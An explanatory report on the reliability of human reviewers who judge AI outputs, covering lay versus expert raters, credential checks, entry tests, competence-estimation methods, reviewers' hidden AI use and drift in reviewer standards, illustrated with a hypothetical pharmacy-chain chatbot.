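Professional error marking is expensive, and some languages have few or no trained people to do it. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tried a simpler rubric in which reviewers highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, without classifying it further, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Bilingual speakers and translators used this rubric, while ten professionals experienced with the full MQM scheme used that scheme and earned twice as much per hour. Both groups judged English-to-German translations from 13 sources.

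Both methods ordered 94.9% of the pairs of sources the same way as an earlier MQM evaluation by a different group of professionals. The simpler method also took 23–32% less time, depending on how the researchers calculated the difference. Reviewers therefore did not need training in a complicated rubric to rank the sources, as long as they knew both languages and had a rubric they could use without training.

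The same experiment also shows that reviewers using the same rubric can count very different numbers of errors. The new group of MQM professionals marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage, while the earlier group had marked 3.37 in the same translations, more than six times as many. Kocmi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the people, though the software and the order of the passages also differed. The two groups ranked the systems almost identically, but their counts would have given a customer very different estimates of the errors per page. The pharmacy chain's 94% is also an absolute figure rather than a ranking, so a stricter group of equally qualified reviewers could lower it a lot.

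WMT has since adopted the simpler rubric for most languages, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The organisers use the term "professional annotators" broadly for their reviewers, who include translators with up to 25 years of experience, university linguists and students. For six of the 16 language pairs, the reviewers are bilingual native speakers with good records on a crowd-work platform. The organisers chose news, fiction, social media and similar texts so that reviewers would not need specialist subject knowledge. Two people score each passage, and everyone working on a language pair also completes one identical task, so the organisers can estimate each person's leniency and reliability.

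Professional translators might have ranked human translations first in 2020 because they favored their colleagues' style. The 2025 results ease that doubt, since human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Experienced reviewers evidently prefer a machine's work when they think it is better.

Professional reviewers still disagree a lot. In two language pairs from the 2023 competition, Almaghout and colleagues found that agreement on MQM scores was well below 0.667, Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. In their own data, which covers 70 language pairs, professionals agreed less when one of the languages was low-resource, meaning it has little digital text.

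### Lay and expert reviewers in medicine and writing

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five licensed physicians and ten laypeople rated the same 90 chatbot answers to questions from a public health forum. The physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on the answers were. The study can therefore test whether laypeople trust the answers that physicians consider sound, but not whether they would have noticed the harmful ones, because nobody asked them to look for harm.

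Further specialisation among physicians has had little measurable effect on their reviews. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning of AI models. Those familiar with a case's specialty gave slightly lower scores than those who were not, but the differences were not statistically significant. The HealthBench physicians did not agree detectably more within their own specialties. Both studies compared doctors only with other doctors, so they are not evidence that laypeople could replace doctors.

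In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with postgraduate training in writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared creative writing passages by human writers and AI models. When the models worked from instructions alone, trained readers favoured the human writers on writing quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.28), while general readers favoured the AI, with an odds ratio of 1.82 (1.53 to 2.15). Values below 1 favour the human writers, and values above 1 favour the AI.

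The two groups therefore reached opposite conclusions, and the difference was far too large to be noise. The general readers hardly agreed with one another (kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained readers), but there were enough of them to measure their average preference precisely.

The gap also depends on the AI system. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared experts and lay readers before and after fine-tuning, which here means further training of a model on a particular author's books. The reported figures imply these preferences on writing quality:

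| AI system | Experts who preferred the human text | Lay readers who preferred the human text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 points |
| Fine-tuned | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 points |

The gap after fine-tuning was not statistically significant. The study suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases that experts had used to recognise AI writing. An organisation that has tested whether lay and expert reviewers are interchangeable should therefore test again when the system changes.

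Experts and lay readers may also want different things from a text. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) sorted readers by the features that predicted their preferences. One of the two main groups, mostly lay readers, prioritized readability, varied vocabulary and complex sentences. A reader who disagrees with an expert because they value these features more has not made a mistake.

### When lay reviewers are the right choice

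Lay reviewers are the right choice when the question is about people like them. A publisher that wants to know whether the public will enjoy a story should ask general readers, despite their kappa of 0.08, because it wants to measure their average opinion. Hwang and colleagues similarly suggest checking automated judges with near-experts if the judge is supposed to imitate ordinary users, and with deep experts who write their own questions if a measure depends on detailed knowledge. Lay reviewers are a poor choice when they would be unable to spot a mistake, as happened with the shop assistants who passed the paracetamol answer.

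There is much less evidence about lived knowledge. The main translation experiments held this knowledge roughly constant, since the raters in both Freitag and colleagues' study and the 2024 study of the simpler rubric were hired native speakers of the language being tested. The laypeople in the medical study resembled a chatbot's users, but they and the physicians rated different qualities. The closest test is probably Rastogi and colleagues' study of harm ratings, which found small differences between demographic groups. None of these experiments shows whether field experts can predict how users will understand an answer.

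The pharmacy chain could therefore ask pharmacists whether the advice is safe, and ask customers what they would do after reading it. That is more informative than asking customers whether they trust the answer. For example, a pharmacist might pass an answer that says to take a tablet on an empty stomach, knowing that this usually means at least an hour before food or two hours after. If several customers say they would take the tablet just before dinner, the chain has found a problem that its pharmacists could easily have missed.

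## How reviewers' qualifications are verified

If a pharmacy chain wants pharmacists to judge its chatbot's answers, it has to check that each reviewer is who they say they are, holds a genuine and current credential, can apply the chain's rubric, and does the work personally instead of passing it to another person or an AI tool. A reviewer can fail any one of these checks while passing the others. For example, a licensed pharmacist might meet the first three conditions and then let a cousin use her account.

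### Identity

Most online platforms check identity when a reviewer opens an account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes the process at companies such as Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI that pays people to train AI models. Applicants give their name and address, confirm their phone number, and supply ID and tax details. These checks are good evidence that someone with those documents took part in the sign-up, but not that the same person logs in later.

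AlgorithmWatch's reporters found people trading such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp. Platforms pay more in Europe and North America, so workers elsewhere want accounts registered there. A man with a Kenyan number asked an undercover reporter for a Spanish phone number and ID, and began opening an Outlier account through a connection that appeared to come from a home in Spain. The reporter stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. The reporters also posed as an account owner offering 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work, and spoke to six interested people in Kenya. One said he was already working on a Canadian account, and another said he had worked on an Italian one.

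Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta then removed about 40 groups and pieces of content. When the reporters tried to buy an account, the seller took $100 and then demanded more, so some of the offers are scams. Another man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, which suggests that its fraud detection catches some of the trade. The investigation does not show how many reviewers use this market.

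A platform can repeat the identity check during the work or monitor the reviewer's screen, but this intrudes on reviewers' privacy. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe in October 2026 about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks. Scale AI rejects the allegations, and regulators had made no finding when the article appeared. The pharmacy chain could avoid most of this problem by using its own staff on its own premises.

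### Credentials

Reviewers have a growing incentive to claim a credential. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters now advertise that rate for attorneys. By contrast, *M2-Verify* (2026), a test of whether AI models can check scientific claims, paid its 92 "domain experts" an average of $14 an hour. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, using the platform's filters for graduate degrees in medicine, nursing, science and similar fields. Such filters usually rely on what people enter in their own profiles, so they don't confirm that a university awarded the degree.

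For a licensed profession, an organisation can look the reviewer up in the public register, which also shows whether the licence is still valid. Anyone can copy a pharmacist's name and number, so the organisation also has to match the entry to the applicant's ID. Neither check detects an account that is traded after it has been verified. One man told AlgorithmWatch's reporters that his team could work on maths, physics and chemistry accounts. If the original owner of such an account had proved a degree in chemistry, the account would still appear to the client to be a chemist's.

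A long record of approved work on Prolific is a poor substitute for a credential, because researchers there approve almost every submission. The experts in *M2-Verify* averaged about 2,500 approved submissions on the platform. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined 712,930 Prolific submissions in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, and found that researchers approved 99.6% of those made with ChatGPT's help and 99.7% of the rest.

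*Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), a proposal for documenting datasets, counts reviewers as non-experts when a report gives no information about them. This may be unfair to an organisation that used experts and forgot to say so, but it is a sensible default for someone challenging the report, because the organisation can easily add the missing information.

Even a genuine credential may have little to do with the task. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the Chinese news site Ifeng whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes the experience of Katya, a former content marketer. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI models, used an AI interviewer to ask her about her CV on camera. The job offer also required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She got 45 minutes' notice of a briefing for her second project, which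 was to rate chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English. A background check does not measure how well someone can rate such conversations.

### Entry tests

An organisation can test whether someone can apply a particular rubric by giving them items with known answers. Meena, Skubisz and colleagues (2025) describe such a test at their company, Centific, in *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs*. Centific hired people to label personal information in 13 language regions, and only candidates who scored at least 85% could start production work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers chose 16 students from 30 pre-screened candidates, trained them on 50 warm-up examples and checked their error rates.

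How much a pass proves depends on the length of the test. Suppose the pharmacy chain uses 20 items and a pass mark of 16, and that a candidate has the same chance *p* of getting each item right, independently of the others. The chance of exactly *k* correct answers is

C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 20. For a candidate who is right 70% of the time, the chances of 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 correct answers are 13.0%, 7.2%, 2.8%, 0.7% and 0.1%, which add up to about 24%. The table gives the chance of passing for three candidates and three tests.

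| Test | Right 70% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 out of 20 | 24% | 63% | 96% |
| 17 out of 20 | 11% | 41% | 87% |
| 40 out of 50 | 8% | 58% | 99% |

Raising the pass mark from 16 to 17 keeps out more weak candidates but also rejects 13% of the good ones instead of 4%. The longer test keeps out more weak candidates and rejects fewer good ones. No test of this length can reliably classify candidates whose true accuracy is right at the pass mark, since they have about an even chance of passing.

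The share of weak reviewers among those who pass also depends on who applies. If half the applicants are weak, answering correctly 70% of the time, and the other half are right 90% of the time, about one in five of those who pass the 20-item test will be weak. If four in five applicants are weak, which is plausible when the pay is good and anyone can apply, half of those who pass will be weak. The 50-item test reduces that to about a quarter. Retakes undo much of the benefit of testing, because a weak candidate allowed three attempts at the 20-item test, with new items each time, has a 56% chance of passing at least once.

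A single overall score can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Suppose 10 of the 20 test items are unsafe, and a candidate recognises every safe item but has only a 60% chance of recognising each unsafe one. This candidate has a 63% chance of scoring 16 or more. If the test also requires at least 8 of the 10 unsafe items to be right, the chance of meeting both requirements falls to 17%.

Even a well-designed test probably overstates candidates' ability, because an organisation can include only items that its experts could settle, and those tend to be easier. It also measures ability rather than effort. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a contractor who had worked for several AI companies and admitted to choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. Someone like this could easily pass an entry test, and only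 checks during the work would catch them.

### Estimating competence without known answers

When an organisation has few items with known correct labels, it can estimate reviewers' competence from items that several of them have judged. The standard method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene. The method assumes that each item has one true label and that each reviewer has fixed error rates, such as the share of unsafe answers they miss and the share of safe answers they wrongly flag.

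Suppose 10% of the chatbot's answers are unsafe. Reviewer A catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Reviewers B and C each catch 40% and wrongly flag 5%. A marks an answer unsafe, but B and C mark it safe, so a majority vote would pass it. The chance of these three verdicts is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324 if the answer is unsafe and 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.009 if it is safe. Multiplying these by the shares of unsafe and safe answers (0.1 and 0.9) gives 0.0324 and 0.0081, so the probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.0324 / (0.0324 + 0.0081) = 80%.

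In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, so the calculation alternates between two steps, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes. It can start with the majority votes as provisional labels and use them to estimate each reviewer's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate how likely each label is for every item, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Yes-or-no verdicts need at least three reviewers, because two provide only three independent proportions from which to estimate five quantities.

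MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a simpler method that Dirk Hovy and colleagues published in 2013. It assumes that a reviewer either gives the true label or picks one out of habit, without regard to the item, so it is well suited to finding people who click through without reading. A reviewer's competence is the probability of giving the true label rather than picking out of habit. A reviewer with a competence of 0.6 who says "safe" 90% of the time when picking out of habit would be right on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 96% of safe answers but only 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of unsafe ones.

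These methods can work well when reviewers make different mistakes. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 reviewers, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With three labels per item, majority votes were right 81.2% of the time and Dawid–Skene 88.2%. With seven labels, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%. Replacing the two bad reviewers with mediocre ones reduced Dawid–Skene's advantage with three labels to about three percentage points.

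### When most reviewers share an error

Dawid–Skene and MACE both assume that reviewers' mistakes are independent given an item's true label. If most reviewers tend to make the same mistake, this assumption is false, and the methods will treat their wrong label as the true one.

Suppose eight shop assistants and two pharmacists judge the same 200 answers, 12 of which are unsafe. Six are obviously dangerous, and everyone flags them. The other six are like the paracetamol answer, and only the pharmacists flag them. Because eight matching verdicts outweigh two, the calculation will label only the six obvious answers unsafe. It will then score the assistants as perfect and count six false alarms against each pharmacist. In MACE, the same six flags would count as evidence of careless clicking. The pharmacists, who are the most competent reviewers, would get the lowest scores, and their votes would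 count for less on other answers too.

Something similar can happen in real panels. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examined Arabic comments that three people had each labelled as sexist or not. The researchers found 19 comments that disparaged women in general but that most annotators had labelled not sexist. In 14 of these, one of the three annotators had chosen "sexist". If the outvoted annotators were right, a method that judges people by their colleagues' labels would have penalised them for being right.

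Shared errors are also common among AI models, which some organisations add to their panels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to estimate an upper limit on how often two models would agree on a false claim. According to the paper, the true rate can be higher than this estimate because the method may treat such agreement as evidence that the models are right.

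More elaborate versions do not solve this. One extension, GLAD, also estimates how difficult each item is, but it rates an item that fools nearly everyone as easy because nearly everyone gives the same answer. The pharmacy chain would need evidence from outside the panel, such as items with known answers about medicines that share an ingredient. For questions of opinion, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that even versions that allow for subgroups of annotators still assume one true label per item, so a reasonable minority view can look like incompetence.

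### Removing reviewers to raise agreement

Some researchers use competence estimates to decide whose work to keep. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had about 2,500 crowd workers judge how long people who tweeted would stay in the city they had tagged. They collected five labels per tweet from workers with approval rates above 95%. If a batch's alpha was below 0.6, they removed all the labels from the worker with the lowest MACE competence score and recalculated, repeating this until alpha reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68. They discarded about 30% of the labels for failed checks or random clicking, and each tweet kept an average of 2.5 labels.

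The 0.68 describes only the workers who remained after screening. The researchers kept removing people until alpha reached 0.6, so the result could not have been below 0.6. Many of the discarded labels were probably worthless, and leaving them out may well have improved the dataset, but another team that hired 2,500 workers in the same way should expect lower agreement from the full group.

This would be true even if all the reviewers were equally good. Some would disagree with the others more often in any one batch by chance, and removing them would raise alpha for that batch without making the remaining reviewers more reliable on the next. If the reviewers are not equally good, the procedure may remove the wrong ones. In the example of the eight assistants and two pharmacists, alpha for all ten is about 0.85. Removing the pharmacists raises it to 1.00 but leaves nobody who would notice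 the six less obvious dangers.

Yu and colleagues also collected labels from AI models, which provide a rough outside comparison. The combined human labels matched the combined AI labels for only 36% of the tweets, although independent labels with the same frequencies would have matched about 46% of the time. This mismatch shows that an alpha of 0.68 among the remaining workers is little evidence that their labels were correct. It doesn't show whether the humans or the models were wrong, and the question was hard to answer from a tweet.

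Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, screened reviewers by comparing their work with an AI model's. Students had linked phrases in car advertisements to a list of the car's features, and the researchers had Google's Gemini repeat all 5,440 tasks. They then compared each of the 44 reviewer identities with Gemini and, where possible, with other reviewers. They had registered in advance a rule to flag anyone who did poorly on both comparisons. It flagged nobody, partly because few tasks had two reviewers.

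The researchers removed two identities anyway because their answers agreed so little with the AI's, and used the AI's answers instead. One had a kappa of 0.03 on 6 tasks and the other had 0.23 on 24. Removing the people who disagreed most with the AI was bound to raise agreement between people and the AI, which went from 0.687 to 0.693. Agreement between people did not change.

The decision was probably right, because the researchers read all 30 records and found obvious misunderstandings, such as linking the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. That manual check is much better evidence than the rise in kappa. The AI had qualified because it agreed with the reviewers about as well as they agreed with one another, so using it to screen them was partly circular. An organisation that screened reviewers this way on a larger scale could gradually replace their judgement with the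 AI's and report the result as human agreement.

Another approach is to improve the rubric and keep all the reviewers. In *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (Minish, Galster and Gilson, 2026), three annotators labeled 100 samples separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines, repeating this until alpha exceeded 0.67. This procedure also stops when agreement passes a chosen value, so someone new would still have to test the guidelines.

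An organisation that removes reviewers should report alpha for the whole panel, the rule for removal and the number removed. It can then measure the remaining reviewers' agreement on new items that were not used to select them. That figure would fairly describe the screened panel, and anyone repeating the review would know to screen their reviewers the same way.

### Whether the reviewer or an AI tool does the work

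A reviewer with a real licence and a good test score may still use a chatbot to judge the outputs. Concern about this grew after a 2023 study estimated that 30–40% of crowd workers used AI, but those workers were summarising text, a task that is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot.

Sehgal and colleagues provide much better evidence. They linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to their Prolific records from December 2022 to February 2026. About 68% used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and the rate did not rise over time. The 21 heaviest users accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, averaging more than 200 each, compared with fewer than seven for everyone else.

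The true rate may be higher than 1%, because most of these people also used other AI services, or lower, because the study covered only regular ChatGPT users. The submissions were also mostly for ordinary research studies on one platform, so the rate could be different among people paid to judge AI outputs. For a small panel, the average rate matters less than how concentrated AI use is among individual reviewers. If one of the pharmacy chain's two reviewers is a heavy user, up to half of the verdicts could come from AI.

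Some reviewers of AI outputs use AI to do their work. Three people who worked on OpenAI's models told Cox that their instructions forbid it, and two of them said that contractors had lost their jobs over it. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The dismissals show that some companies enforce the rule, but they don't show how often people break it unnoticed. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved and paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions made under instructions that clearly prohibited AI.

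Detecting AI use is difficult even when reviewers write text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) report that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-written ones. The researchers' most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work. In an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who check OpenAI contractors' work are instructed to judge the overall pattern rather than use AI detectors, because detectors are unreliable. A reviewer who only clicks "safe" or "unsafe" leaves no writing style to examine. About half of the assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved ratings, choices or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector does not cover.

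Reviewers' undetected use of AI can make the AI system they are reviewing look better than it is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw an AI model's suggested labels often adopted them. When measured against these labels, the model's accuracy score on some categories was up to 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than against labels from annotators who saw no suggestions. The researchers showed the suggestions openly, but secret use of AI would probably have a similar effect.

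Copying answers from a chatbot can make a panel look more reliable, since two reviewers who copy the same chatbot will agree almost perfectly. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a check that excludes this kind of agreement. The organisation labels the items with an AI model, then checks whether reviewers agree with each other beyond what the AI's labels explain.

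Suppose the AI marks 180 of the pharmacy chain's answers safe. Two attentive reviewers both flag the same 9 and pass the other 171, so they agree on every answer. If the chain instead compares one reviewer's verdict on one answer with the other's verdict on a different, randomly chosen answer, the verdicts match about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). The score is the difference, 9.5 percentage points. Two reviewers who copy the AI pass all 180, so their verdicts always match in both comparisons and their score is zero.

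In tests on two sets of subjective labels with simulated cheats, the method was the most robust of those compared when panels mixed honest and dishonest reviewers. It works best when the organisation uses the same AI model as the cheats, because different models' labels can share patterns that the check does not remove. It is designed to catch people who copy an AI or answer at random, and is much less able to catch someone who forms an opinion and then selectively replaces it with the chatbot's. The chain could check for this by having reviewers judge some of the answers under supervision, without AI, and seeing whether their verdicts change.

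## Repeated-rating studies: how reviewers' standards differ and move

A licence and a good test score describe a reviewer at the time of the check, but they don't show whether the reviewer will apply the same standard as a colleague, or the same standard six months later. Two recent studies measured this, one by asking people to score the same item twice and the other by following a small team of reviewers for five months.

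### One research idea, scored twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score research ideas in two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Each round contained six ideas from an AI system and one from a recent published paper in the researcher's field, all in the same format. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but participants did not know that an idea would be repeated.

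The participants gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10. The reliability of a single score for the repeated idea was 0.586 (95% interval 0.348 to 0.759), and the typical error in one score was 1.585 points. The difference between two scores contains the error of both, so a change has to exceed 1.96 × √2 × 1.585 = 4.4 points before it is clearly more than noise. A participant could therefore move from a 4 to an 8 without really changing their mind.

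Even the 0.586 may slightly overstate reliability. Participants in different fields scored different published ideas, so the calculation can't separate better ideas from more generous participants. Someone who gives everything a high score in both rounds makes the scores look more reliable.

The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant (interval −0.12 to 1.01, p = 0.121). Both the size and the significance of the rise depend heavily on a few people. Leaving out the most extreme participant reduces the rise to 0.31 and increases reliability to 0.671, which implies that this person raised their score by 8 or 9 points. Leaving out the three most extreme makes the rise significant, at 0.48, and leaving out four makes it non-significant again. In a separate group of 24 people who scored all seven ideas twice, the average rose by only 0.13.

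Despite its title, the study therefore provides much stronger evidence that individual scores were unstable than that scores rose across participants. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria. The length of the gap, the time of day and the order of the ideas did not explain the changes in score.

### The AI system's vanishing gain

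Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues used the first-round scores to tune the automated judge that chose which AI ideas to show. The AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher on average, but the unchanged idea's score rose by more. After the researchers subtracted each participant's change on that idea, the AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than in the first round. Many developers would report the uncorrected gain as an improvement.

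The interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible. The correction relies on one repeated idea per person, and each of those scores is noisy. Subtracting the separate group's 0.13 instead would leave a gain of 0.16, but that group was made up of different people. The study gives no good evidence that tuning improved the ideas, but it doesn't show that tuning failed. Repeating several ideas per person would have given a clearer answer, but it would have lengthened a survey that already took 20 to 30 minutes.

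### Repeat judgements in other tasks

People also change their minds about AI answers written for them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to a question they had asked earlier. One of the answers used personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, the difference between those rates could be due to chance, but the researchers tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

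One explanation is that people sometimes have no settled opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies an idea from political science, the "non-attitude", which is an answer someone gives because the survey requires one. Such answers show no consistency over time. According to the paper, people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, which fits the higher rate for strong preferences.

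A reviewer can label repeated items fairly consistently and still change standards. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether contrasts such as "rather than" in research papers were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, the first annotator kept 61 labels and the second kept 67. But the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for 2026 papers rose from 5.6% in one batch to 10.0% in the next, which they labelled on a different day. Only two of this annotator's repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed from "annoying" to another label, too few changes to reveal the shift.

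Performance can also vary within one sitting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined crowd workers who labelled small photographs with known correct answers. One worker improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers chose this worker as an example of drift, so the case does not show how common the pattern is.

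### Quality, severity and noise

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied the company micro1's regular reviews of the AI agent it uses to interview job candidates by voice and video. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a checklist of nine technical matters such as delays, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Reviewer A worked on every batch, reviewer B joined in May, and reviewer C scored 47 recordings in a single batch.

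micro1's *Decoding the Economics of AI* (2026), an announcement of an online event, lists Mark Esposito, one of the two economists, as the company's chief economist. This tie is a reason for caution about the finding that the agent improved, which is good publicity for micro1. The finding that its reviewers applied very different standards is less flattering.

The study uses a simple model of a score:

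score = system quality + reviewer severity + noise

System quality is the same for every recording in a batch. Severity is a fixed amount for each reviewer, negative for a strict one, and noise covers everything else, including differences between interviews. In batches that both reviewers scored, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's. The batch, which reflects when the interview took place, explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

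It follows from the model that the raw average can change for two reasons:

change in raw average = change in system quality + change in average severity

Suppose reviewer A scores everything in March, and by August reviewer B scores half of it. That change alone lowers the average score by 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.40. If the agent has really improved by 0.53 standard deviations, which is Zhang and Esposito's estimate for the whole period, the raw average will rise by only 0.13, about a quarter of the real improvement.

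Something very similar happened at micro1, where B's share of the scoring rose from zero to 43% between 9 May and 10 August. The corrected score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. Over the whole period, the raw score rose by just 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.102 after correction.

A change of reviewers could just as easily make outputs look better when they haven't improved, which may explain the pharmacy chain's lower unsafe rate in June.

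### Why overlapping reviewers make the correction possible

In the batch of 29 June, reviewer A scored 145 interviews and reviewer B scored 149, and B's average was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Both were judging the same agent in the same period, so a change in the agent can't explain the gap. After estimating the gap from several shared batches, the company can convert B's scores to A's scale and compare months with different mixes of reviewers.

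If A had left on the day B arrived, a drop in scores could have meant a worse agent or a stricter reviewer, and no statistical method could have told which. The two reviewers don't have to score the same recordings, although doing so would remove error caused by differences between interviews. Reviewers who never work on the same batch can also be compared through a colleague who overlaps with both.

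The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **Fair assignment.** Within a batch, neither reviewer gets the harder interviews. If B had received more of the recordings with poor connections, B would look stricter than they are.
- **Comparable batches.** The mix of interviews stays similar over time. The share of interviews for software jobs actually rose from 17% in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for April's job postings to 44% for August's.
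- **Constant severity.** The gap between reviewers stays the same. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across nine shared batches, more than chance would explain (p = 0.015).
- **A stable common standard.** The reviewers do not all become stricter or more lenient together.

The varying gap does not seem to have distorted the overall trend much. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no correction for B, rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, slightly more than the corrected 0.102. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies Rasch models to AI, and these models also normally assume that each reviewer's severity is constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) proposes a version that relaxes this assumption.

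A shared change of standard is harder to deal with. If A and B had both become more lenient by 0.1 standard deviations a month, the gap between them would have stayed the same and the agent would have appeared to improve at almost exactly the rate the study reports. The 0.44-point rise in the Duke study was about 0.18 standard deviations in roughly three weeks. It may have been chance, but its interval extends to about 0.41, so a shared shift large enough to matter is hard to rule out.

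Steady agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their standards stayed the same. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated how chatbots handled conversations about suicide. Their agreement was 0.81 for the first 30 conversations and 0.77 for all 90. The researchers held check-ins with the clinicians during the study and do not know whether agreement would have fallen further without them. Whatever effect the check-ins had, the clinicians could all have become more lenient and still agreed with each other.

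Zhang and Esposito therefore looked for evidence that did not come from the reviewers. Candidates' complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to their complaints about other technical problems. The number of interview complaints did not fall over the whole period, but the number of interviews roughly doubled between May and September. These figures support the view that the agent improved, although the change in the mix of applicants may also have affected how many people complained.

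A second set of scores can also help distinguish a change in a reviewer's standard from a change in the agent. In mid-May, overall impression scores for a test version of the agent began to fall. They averaged 8.5 out of 10 in the four weeks before the decline and 3.9 around its low point, while the checklist scores hardly moved. One reviewer had given nearly all of the impression scores, so that person's standard might have changed. But impressions of the public version stayed flat over the same weeks, which suggests that the test version had a fault the checklist did not cover. The company's engineers changed the agent's reconnection system several times in June, but the decline had begun about three weeks before the first change.

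### How often to repeat an evaluation

A score also loses value because the system changes after the review. Zhang and Esposito derive a formula for the best interval between evaluations by weighing the cost of reviewing against the cost of relying on old results. It uses three quantities:

- *c*, the cost of one batch of reviews
- *q*, how fast the system's quality wanders, measured as the variance it adds each week
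- *L*, the weekly cost of being wrong about quality by one standard deviation. (The paper calls this kappa, but it has nothing to do with agreement.)

If the cost of a mistake grows with its square, being wrong by half a standard deviation costs a quarter of *L*. Uncertainty about the system grows by *q* each week, so over an interval of *h* weeks it averages *qh*/2 more than it was just after the review. The total weekly cost that depends on the interval is then

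*c*/*h* + *Lqh*/2

The first part falls as the interval gets longer and the second part rises. Their sum is smallest when

*h* = √(2*c* / (*Lq*))

Suppose a batch costs the pharmacy chain $2,000 and a one-standard-deviation mistake costs it $25,000 a week. If the chatbot's quality typically moves by 0.1 standard deviations in a week, *q* is 0.01 and the best interval is √(4,000 / 250) = 4 weeks. If quality moved twice as fast, *q* would be four times as large and the interval would fall to two weeks. The formula assumes that each batch is large enough to leave little sampling error.

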